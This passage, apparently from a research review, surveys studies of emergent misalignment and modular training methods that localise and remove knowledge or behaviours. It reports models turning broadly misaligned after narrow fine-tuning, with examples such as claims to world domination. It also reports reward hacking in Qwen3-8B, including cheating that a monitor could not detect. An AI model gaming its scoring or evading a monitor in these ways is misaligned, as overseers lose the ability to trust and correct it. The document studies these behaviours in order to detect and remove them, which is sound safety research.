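The strongest of these is a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The researchers limited the strength of both interventions so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.

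Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. A score contains much less information than a written example of bad advice, so they suggest that training may draw on a representation the model already has. The retrained model sometimes referred to a different character in its written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona". In a model fine-tuned on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

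In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that features for the field itself, such as medicine or law, would cancel out. Fine-tuning on harmful advice produced misalignment rates of 17–35%. Adding a single feature for a "harmful jailbreak persona" to an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B produced a rate of 62%. Changing one feature reduced the rate in some misaligned models to about 1%.

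These are the best cases. Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 candidates per model by reading descriptions of the features, and only about a fifth of them caused misalignment. Features drawn at random from those that had shifted most during fine-tuning caused far less, with an average misalignment rate of 0.06–0.20%, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the selected ones. The size of a feature's shift did not predict how much misalignment it caused, and most of the features that shifted strongly had nothing to do with harm.

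Their results also make it unlikely that a single hidden malicious character explains the misalignment. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B each caused a different kind of misalignment on the same question: claims to world domination, prescriptions about how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilisation. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it from the fine-tuned models. A feature can therefore be enough to cause misalignment even if fine-tuning did not act through it.

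Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the origin of these features. The documents that activated them most were about villains and domination, as one would expect if the model had learned its characters from stories. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Villainous content is evidently not enough, and the text may also have to show the Assistant giving harmful answers, although the machine-written style could be what matters instead.

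### Removing a persona subspace

Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues chose their features by looking at models that were already misaligned, whereas Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fixed the directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same response twice, once after saying the speaker was dangerously reckless and once after saying the speaker was cautious. Since the response was identical, differences between the hidden states had to come from what the model had been told about the speaker. The main directions of difference formed a four-dimensional persona subspace within the 5,120-dimensional hidden space. Nadaf did this separately for four fields, including code, and the four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

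Nadaf then intervened on this subspace during fine-tuning and in the original model:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Added to activations of the original model | up to 45.4% | none with a random vector of the same length |
| Removed from weight gradients throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |

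Removing the subspace from the activations means deleting that part of the hidden state whenever the model runs. Removing it from the gradients means that training can't adjust the matrices that write to the hidden state in these directions. This second intervention stops fine-tuning from teaching those matrices to write the bad character directly, but it can fail because fine-tuning can still change other parts of the hidden state that later layers use to produce the character. For example, suppose the hidden state has two entries, the second of which represents the persona, and a later layer already adds twice the first entry to the second. If fine-tuning can't write to the second entry, it can still raise the first by 3, and the later layer will then raise the second by 6. Deleting the second entry from the hidden state would remove this increase wherever it came from.

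Nadaf similarly concludes that the parameter changes behind the misalignment lie in different directions from those in which it appears in the activations. Training that could change the matrices only along the persona subspace still led to 11.5% misaligned answers, so changes there can cause misalignment, but they aren't necessary. The comparison is slightly inexact because the activation experiments involved training seven types of matrix and the gradient experiments only two. Still, it shows that we can know where a character appears in the activations without knowing which parameters put it there. The persona part made up only 0.3% of the total parameter change, and subtracting it after fine-tuning left the misalignment in place.

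The result for activations also has limits. Removing the subspace wiped out the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so Nadaf can't say whether the intervention removed a tendency towards misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions but probably carried less of the hidden state, which makes it a weak control. The answers did become more coherent, however, so the removal had not simply broken the model. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%. The subspace seems necessary for misalignment to develop in this model, but once it has developed, much of it can apparently occur without the subspace.

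Finding the subspace in advance doesn't prove that the model treats training data as evidence about an author. Nadaf compares this explanation with a simpler one, in which training on a narrow task changes some directions that happen to affect unrelated behaviour. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than a step on the same code with an educational framing. But a step on ordinary chat pushed it further than either measure of code alone would suggest, and after training, the models trained with the educational framing gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on insecure code (4.5–8.0%, against 1.8–5.2%). This smaller model therefore didn't show the contrast in behaviour that made the original discovery striking.

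### Does the ability to keep characters apart break down?

Persona selection changes the mixture weights, p(z | prompt), but not the characters, p(next | prompt, z). In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that the characters deteriorate too. They asked four models to play 100 people, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and to rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5. Each model rated every statement ten times per character, before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on insecure code, and after fine-tuning on secure code.

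Fine-tuning on insecure code made the answers more extreme. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings that were 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. The same character's answers also became less consistent when questions were repeated. The consistency score, the inverse of the typical spread between repetitions, fell by 75% on average with insecure code and by 60% with secure code, so most of the loss comes from fine-tuning in general. The changes don't reflect a general loss of ability, because the models did about as well as before on a general knowledge test, and GPT-4o still made no mistakes when it had to look up a number in a table and return it in the same format.

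Costa and Vicente also examined the hidden states of Qwen3-235B for 1,000 characters. They measured in how many directions the characters effectively differ with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the characters along one direction. If the variances are 5 and 5, PR is 100/50 = 2. If they are 9 and 1, PR is 100/82 = 1.2, because nearly all the variation is along one direction. Moving all the characters equally far towards evil would leave PR unchanged, so a fall in PR must have another cause. In the last layer, PR was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, about 7 percentage points beyond the change after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the difference between the two kinds of code was only half a percentage point.

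This is some evidence that fine-tuning does more than give an existing character more weight, but "collapse" is a strong word for it. The characters became cruder and less stable, but they did not blend into one, and their average answers moved further apart, by 70% across the four models. The study trained only one model per condition for the analysis of hidden states, and did not test whether restoring the lost variety would reduce misalignment. Reweighting and deterioration can occur together, and because many mixtures are possible, we can't cleanly tell from answers alone how much each contributes to a change in behaviour.

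### Explanations without a character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data and needs no evil persona. For each of 822 test questions, they measured the distance between the original model's hidden state and its average hidden state for the training questions. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always falls as distance grows. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

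The correlation looks stronger than it would for single questions, because the researchers averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer for each setting. Three of the four datasets consist of requests for advice, and for these, open-ended questions were also closer to the training data. Such questions leave more room for a harmful answer, so part of the effect may not come from distance. This doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where the researchers found no strong link between how open-ended a question was and its distance from the training data.

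Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data without changing its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code. This reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% and affected the direction in which the hidden states moved. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of about zero. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%.

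These results are a problem for the idea that every harmful dataset activates the same villainous character. Nadaf found that models trained on medical, financial and sports advice had shifted in nearly the same direction, but all three datasets consist of advice, so the shared format may explain the similarity. The results are less of a problem for a mixture of several characters, which would also fit the different kinds of misalignment in Gemma 2.

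To test the persona explanation, Li and colleagues told models to be evil. The correlation between distance and harm averaged only −0.08, which they take as evidence that emergent misalignment differs from a switch of character. But the correlation varied widely between models, from −0.66 to +0.69, and in OLMo the instruction gave almost the same correlation as fine-tuning (−0.66 and −0.65). The instruction is also present in every prompt, so it should favour the evil character whatever the question, whereas fine-tuning might raise that character's weight mainly on questions that resemble the training data. The mixture formula allows this because the weights depend on the prompt. The comparison is therefore evidence against a complete switch of character, but not against a partial one.

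Distance is an incomplete explanation too. Adding a random token to the end of a question barely changes its meaning but could change the harm score considerably, and distance did not predict these changes. Distance also does not explain why a model that has learned to write insecure code would answer a nearby question about politics with malice rather than, say, incompetence.

Other explanations concern training itself. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that becoming harmful in general is a more stable solution, with a lower loss, than becoming harmful in only one field. This could be true with or without personas, and a character that already exists in the model would be one reason the general solution is easy to reach. The persona account has more difficulty explaining misalignment after training on harmless data, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences,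 which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists among the known causes. Such preferences are weak evidence of malice, although a model might still associate them with contrary or mocking characters.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) attributes the effect to training for too long. Models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping early avoided the misalignment. The effect was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. The timing shows that a model can learn the narrow task without the broad change, but it doesn't rule out a hidden character, because Bayesian weights can also change late. A character with a prior of 0.001 whose odds double with each piece of evidence has a weight of 3% after five pieces and 51% after ten. To distinguish slow inference from overtraining, researchers could track the persona subspace during fine-tuning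 and check whether it starts to shift before the answers do.

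## Training a model so that knowledge has a known place

Apart from the group lasso experiments on small networks, the studies discussed so far searched for structure that training happened to produce. Developers can instead choose where a kind of knowledge should go and train the model to store it there, so they don't have to search for it. But they still have to show that removing that part of the model removes the knowledge, and training this way may make the model worse.

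### One expert per dataset

The most direct way is to sort the training text by domain and train each expert on only one domain. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues did this in 2021 with DEMix, which has one expert per domain in every layer. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues note in *Gradient Routing* (2024) that disabling a domain's experts gives roughly the same model as never training on that domain.

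*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar division to data that the owners cannot share, such as hospital records. Each owner starts with the same model, trained on public web text, and builds a version with two experts per layer, both copies of the public model's feed-forward layer. The owner freezes one copy and the attention layers, then trains the other copy on the private data. The frozen copy keeps the new expert compatible with the public model and so with other owners' experts. Experts trained without the frozen copy diverged so much that they were hard to combine.

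The merged model needs a router, but nobody can train one on all the data. Each owner therefore trains only one row r of the router, which starts as the average embedding of the owner's documents. In training, each expert competes only with the public one, so the scores of two private experts were never compared. To make the private experts less likely to win by accident, Shi and colleagues add a negative constant b to their scores and choose expert i over the public expert only if

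rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

Here x is the token's hidden state. If the public expert scores 1.0 and the news expert scores 1.2, adding a constant of −0.3 lowers the news expert's score to 0.9, so the token goes to the public expert.

The tests used seven datasets that stood in for private ones, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts. The largest model has 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active. Combining the experts gave an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model across 31 tasks. The merged model also did better than a standard MoE model trained on all the data with the same amount of computation, so dividing knowledge this way did not visibly reduce performance.

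Only one expert per layer and its router row are trained on a given dataset, so deleting them removes everything the model learned from that dataset. No ablation of an ordinary model can guarantee this. But the deletion may not remove every fact in the dataset. If a fact appears both in the news articles and on public web pages, the model can still reproduce it without the news expert. That expert also contains much besides news, because it started as a copy of the public model's feed-forward layers.

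In 2023, Gururangan and colleagues clustered text automatically, without labels, and trained one expert on each cluster. Each latent cluster therefore has its own expert by design, whereas a cluster found in a finished model's gradients may not match any component. But because the clusters divide texts rather than skills, each expert has to learn skills that every cluster requires, such as grammar, unless the experts share parameters that already provide them.

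### One pool of experts per document

Wang, Bhagia and Min (*EMO*, 2026) object that domain labels are hard to obtain and often ambiguous, and that they commit the model to a division people chose in advance. Their method instead uses only the boundaries between documents. Tokens in the same document usually belong to the same domain, so the method makes them all choose their experts from a shared pool.

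To form the pool, they average the router's probabilities over all the tokens of a document and keep the d experts with the highest averages. Suppose a layer has four experts, the pool has room for two, and one expert runs per token. The document has two tokens:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router's probabilities for token A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Router's probabilities for token B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
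| Average | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 3. Token A goes to expert 1, as it would have without the pool. Token B would have gone to expert 4 but now goes to expert 3, whose probability becomes 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6 after rescaling. Another document may have a different pool, and the model is given no information about which documents belong together. If documents about medicine end up with similar pools, the model has learned to group them.

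The size of the pool matters too. In shorter training runs, Wang, Bhagia and Min fixed it at 32 of 128 experts. The model scored 36.6% on MMLU when they kept 32 experts per layer, but only 33.6% with all of them and 29.6% with eight. When they instead drew the size at random for each document, from the number of experts active per token up to all of them, the scores rose to 37.0%, 38.1% and 33.7% respectively.

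The pool rule also conflicts with load balancing within small batches, which spreads each document's tokens over many experts, and this conflict made training unstable. Wang, Bhagia and Min solved the problem by measuring the load over many more documents at once, so different documents could use different experts as long as the total load was even across experts.

### How well EMO works as a whole and in part

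The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and eight run per token. The researchers trained it on a trillion tokens and compared it with a standard MoE model with the same architecture and training data. In their results, EMO performs slightly but fairly consistently worse than the standard model, although they say it matches.

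| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with free answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO is behind on four of the five. It was also behind on the same four in a pair of models trained on 130 billion tokens, so the differences are probably not just noise.

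Wang, Bhagia and Min tested whether a domain needs only some of the experts, using subjects such as mathematics, physics and history from MMLU and MMLU-Pro. For each subject, they ranked the experts by average routing probability on a few sample questions and deleted all but the highest-ranked ones in every layer. EMO lost about 1 percentage point with a quarter of its experts and about 3 with an eighth. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points with the same fractions.

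Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, and EMO's full score is 17.8 points above that. With a quarter of the experts it scores 41.4%, still 16.4 points above guessing, and with an eighth it scores 39.9%, or 14.9 points above. If the standard model lost 15 points on this test, it would be only about 2 points better than guessing.

This is good evidence that a small set of experts, together with the attention layers and the shared expert, is sufficient for most of what the full model does in a subject. It does not show that those experts are necessary, because the deleted experts might have been able to answer the same questions. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that operators could switch off groups of experts for unwanted subjects, such as gambling on a service for children. To support that use, they would have to delete only the experts for a subject and check that the model can no longer answer questions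 about it.

The researchers also clustered tokens by their routing. In the standard model, the clusters corresponded to kinds of word, such as prepositions or proper names. In EMO, they corresponded to subjects, such as health or US politics, and tokens from the same document mostly fell into the same cluster. The pool rule makes tokens from the same document more likely to cluster together, but it does not require two documents about health to use similar experts, so the rule alone does not explain the subject clusters.

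### Controlling which parameters learn from a text

FlexOlmo and EMO control which experts run. Gradient routing controls which parameters learn. Normally, training compares the model's prediction with the actual text and changes every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a number that depends on the text:

change in a parameter = −η · m · gradient

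Here η is the step size, and m is 1 if this text may update the parameter and 0 if it may not. In the simplest version, the entire model still contributes to the prediction. After training, developers can delete the part reserved for a topic.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues reserved a single entry of the hidden state, in layers 6 to 18 of a 303-million-parameter model, for predictions of the word "California". After training, the output words most closely aligned with this entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had applied the restriction only to "California". They could make the model write about California by adding to this entry alone. A feature usually spans many dimensions, but here training aligned one with a dimension the researchers had chosen in advance.

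The researchers also trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. They added new neurons to some layers, made these neurons learn most from the forest stories, and deleted them after training. When some forest stories were unlabelled and treated as ordinary ones, gradient routing removed more than filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training. Removal was measured by how much the loss on forest stories rose. DEMix did worst. Deleting its forest expert slightly improved the model's predictions of forest stories, unless every forest story had been labelled.

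### Why unlabelled text follows labelled text

Surprisingly, a method can remove what a model learned from texts that nobody had labelled. Cloud and colleagues call the explanation absorption, and a toy model with two parameters illustrates it. Parameter a belongs to the part that stays, and b belongs to the part that developers will delete. Both start at zero, and the model predicts texts on the topic well if a + b = 1.

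Labelled texts can change only b. Suppose they have raised b to 0.9, so that the remaining error on an unlabelled text about the same topic is 0.1. If training corrects this error by changing both parameters equally, a rises to 0.05 and b to 0.95. Deleting b then leaves 5% of what the model had learned.

With filtering, developers throw the labelled texts away and there is no b, so the unlabelled texts raise a to 1. a also rises to 1 in DEMix, because unlabelled texts run only through the general expert and b cannot reduce the error that a learns from. Absorption therefore requires the reserved part to run on unlabelled text, and to have learned enough from labelled text to be useful there.

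### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The 2024 method blocks the error signal at chosen points on its way back through the network, which also changes what earlier layers learn. It also leaves some parameters outside the reserved part open to the topic. Selective gradient masking lets the signal pass through the network normally and cancels the unwanted changes just before they take effect. It reserves one attention head and a few neurons in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently:

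| Text | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic | The whole model | Only the reserved parameters |
| Unlabelled | The whole model | All parameters |
| Labelled as something else | The model with the reserved parameters at zero | Only the other parameters |

Training on the third kind of text teaches the model to work without the reserved part, so deleting that part later does less damage. But the label for this kind has to be reliable, because a text on the topic given this label by mistake would teach the topic directly to the rest of the model. The researchers therefore leave most of the other text unlabelled, 90% of it in their main experiment.

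The researchers measured absorption in a model with 64 million parameters, trained on stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, the leakage into the rest of the model was equivalent to training on only 0.7% of the unlabelled text. Leakage also fell steadily as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

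The researchers then checked which parameters unlabelled text would change if they blocked nothing. Relative to the size of the reserved parameters, Spanish text changed them far more than English text did, which fits the absorption explanation. English text changed the other parameters more than Spanish text did, but by a smaller margin, so the size of the changes does not fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into those parameters.

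### Testing removal by relearning

A model can perform badly on a topic even though most of the knowledge is still in its parameters. To test for this, researchers train the model again on a little text about the topic and measure how quickly it recovers. A model that has only lost access to the knowledge should need much less text than one that never had it. Any model can learn the topic eventually, so the test needs a comparison with a model trained on data with the topic filtered out.

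Shilov and colleagues ran this test on models with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared their method with two filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They trained a fourth model on all the text and then applied RMU, a method that fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its hidden states on the unwanted topic. The table shows how much retraining each model needed to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model.

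| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

RMU had evidently left much of the knowledge in place. Removing the reserved part worked about as well as never training the model on the articles. But the model with that part removed was also slightly worse in general, and a worse model might relearn more slowly. The researchers therefore compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general ability. It recovered in about the same number of steps as the weakly filtered model, but its loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was only superficially gone.

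An earlier test by Cloud and colleagues shows why a rise in loss straight after deletion can mislead. They trained a 700-million-parameter model so that it learned 20 technical words from a sensitive field of biology mainly in 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts from the field and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it had damaged the model generally. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then let it relearn from two texts in the field. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before deletion on texts from the field, compared with 0.03 on web text. The effect was nearly as large when they left the 20 words out of the calculation, so the neurons had taken on more than those words. However, relearning from two texts is a mild test, and the researchers did not compare the model with one that had never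 seen the field.

### What the separation costs

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Shilov and colleagues converted them into differences in training computation. A penalty of 5% means that the model performs like an ordinary one trained with 5% less computation. Removing the reserved part led to a penalty of 5% on general topics (they also give it as 6%), 38% on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and 99% on biology. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the penalty was 7% with the weak filter and 67% with the strict one. On biology, it was about 95% with either filter. The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general topics because they spent the same computation on fewer subjects.

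Even before its biology part was removed, the model had a penalty of 85% on biology, meaning it had learned no more of the subject than an ordinary model would with 15% of the computation. The method gave biology a known place but kept the model from learning most of it, perhaps because articles labelled as biology could change only one head and 64 neurons per layer.

When the researchers reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles also change the word embeddings and the second matrix of each feed-forward layer, the penalty before removal shrank to 30%. After removal it was 88%, so this model kept somewhat more biology than the strict version did. Its general knowledge was about as good as an ordinary model's. A developer who wants to give trusted users the full model and everyone else the reduced one would still prefer this version.

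*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method, GRAM, that makes the same trade-off for several topics at once. GRAM trains a large core module together with a small add-on module for each restricted capability. Labels on the training text, rather than a learned router, determine which module learns from it. Operators can then switch on a different set of add-ons for each user. A setting controls how much the text for an add-on also changes the core. Raising it makes the model better at the restricted capability but makes that capability harder to switch off.

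### Gradient routing in larger models

Shilov and colleagues trained only small language models, and they call their results a proof of concept. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to much larger models by using it in fine-tuning. They freeze a finished model and add two sets of new neurons to each feed-forward layer. When a monitor flags an answer as bad behaviour, only one of the sets learns from it, and the researchers delete that set after training.

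The behaviour was reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Qwen3-8B had to solve number puzzles in code and could cheat in three ways, but the monitor could detect only one. With both sets of neurons active, the model cheated in up to 38% of cases. After the deletion it almost never cheated, and it solved puzzles more often than before fine-tuning. When the researchers instead lowered the score of every flagged answer, the model learned to cheat in a way the monitor could not detect, and did so in about 26% of cases. When they trained both sets on everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated in about 22% of cases, so the deletion works only if training has first separated the behaviour.

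Ward and colleagues obtained a similar result by training Qwen3-32B on examples from other models. Qwen3-32B has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the Wikipedia model. But gradient routing here determines only where the model stores what it learns during fine-tuning. Everything it learned earlier stays wherever it was in the frozen parameters.

### A quarter of a million experts per layer

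*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) makes the experts so small and numerous that each should be able to specialise in one thing, without being assigned a topic in advance. Each layer has 262,144 experts, compared with 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Storing that many separate experts would take far too much memory, so Park and colleagues build each one from two matrices that other experts share. In one of their two designs, a layer has 512 versions of the first matrix and 512 of the second. Any first matrix can be paired with any second, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Training includes one penalty for using the experts unevenly and another for spreading a token over several experts instead of strongly favoring one.

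Some of the experts look very specific, with one responding to chemical compounds and another to US states. The letters "Bay" activate one expert in "Bay Area" and a different one in "Bayesian". Park and colleagues trained models of this kind with up to 4.1 billion parameters. Averaged over eight tests without examples in the prompt, these models scored 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points lower than dense models of similar size.

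To remove a subject, they deleted the experts whose routing probability was at least twice as high for that subject as for any other. They did this for 14 subject areas and measured accuracy on MMLU. Accuracy on the targeted subject fell by 5.5 points for chemistry and 4.7 for biology, but by only 1.2 for physics and 0.8 for law, with an average of 2.7 across all 14. Since a Monet model with 1.4 billion parameters scores only about 10 points above guessing on the whole test, most of what it knew about a typical subject seems to have survived.

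Removing a programming language worked better. In a version of the model trained on code, the researchers deleted the experts for one language at a time and counted the problems the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

| Language removed | Change in that language | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
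| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |

The effect is specific, and the test includes closely related skills as controls. Programming languages may be an easy case, though, because a few symbols can often identify them, while a question about law can look much like one about history.

Deleting an expert in Monet doesn't delete its parameters. Each expert combines two halves, and each half belongs to 512 experts, so removing a half would damage all of them. The deletion removes only one combination, and both halves remain in use elsewhere. The accuracy figures describe the model right after the deletion. A relearning test would be especially informative because further training might restore the lost ability from the parameters that are still present.

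### What this means for ordinary models

Comparing EMO with its standard counterpart is the most informative test for ordinary models, because the two share an architecture and training data but differ in their training rules. If a quarter of the experts is nearly enough for a subject in EMO but far from enough in the standard model, the architecture cannot be the obstacle. Wang, Bhagia and Min also tried a more elaborate method of choosing which experts to keep. It helped the standard model when many experts remained, but performance still fell sharply with few. The simpler method had apparently not just missed the right experts, although a better method might find smaller sets than these two did.

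Applying the pool rule late in training also has a considerable effect. The researchers took a standard model already trained on a trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with the rule in force. It scored 42.3% on MMLU with all its experts and 38.8% with a quarter of them, a loss of 3.5 points. EMO lost 1.4 points in the same test, and standard models lost about 10. Further training with the rule can therefore make an ordinary MoE model more modular without starting from scratch.

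Park and colleagues found a similar contrast when they applied their criterion to OLMoE, a standard MoE model. No expert's routing probability was twice as high for one subject as for every other. OLMoE has only 64 experts per layer, so each has to handle a much wider range of material than one of Monet's, which makes the criterion harder to meet.

Standard training does little to keep subjects apart within a model, because the loss depends only on the model's predictions, whichever parameters produce them. Localisation appears when developers add a rule that favours it. The penalty in these experiments was often modest, at most 2 points on EMO's tests and about 5% of the computation for general topics with selective gradient masking. The rules localised whole subjects, languages or behaviours, but none of the experiments localised a single fact that appears in many kinds of text.
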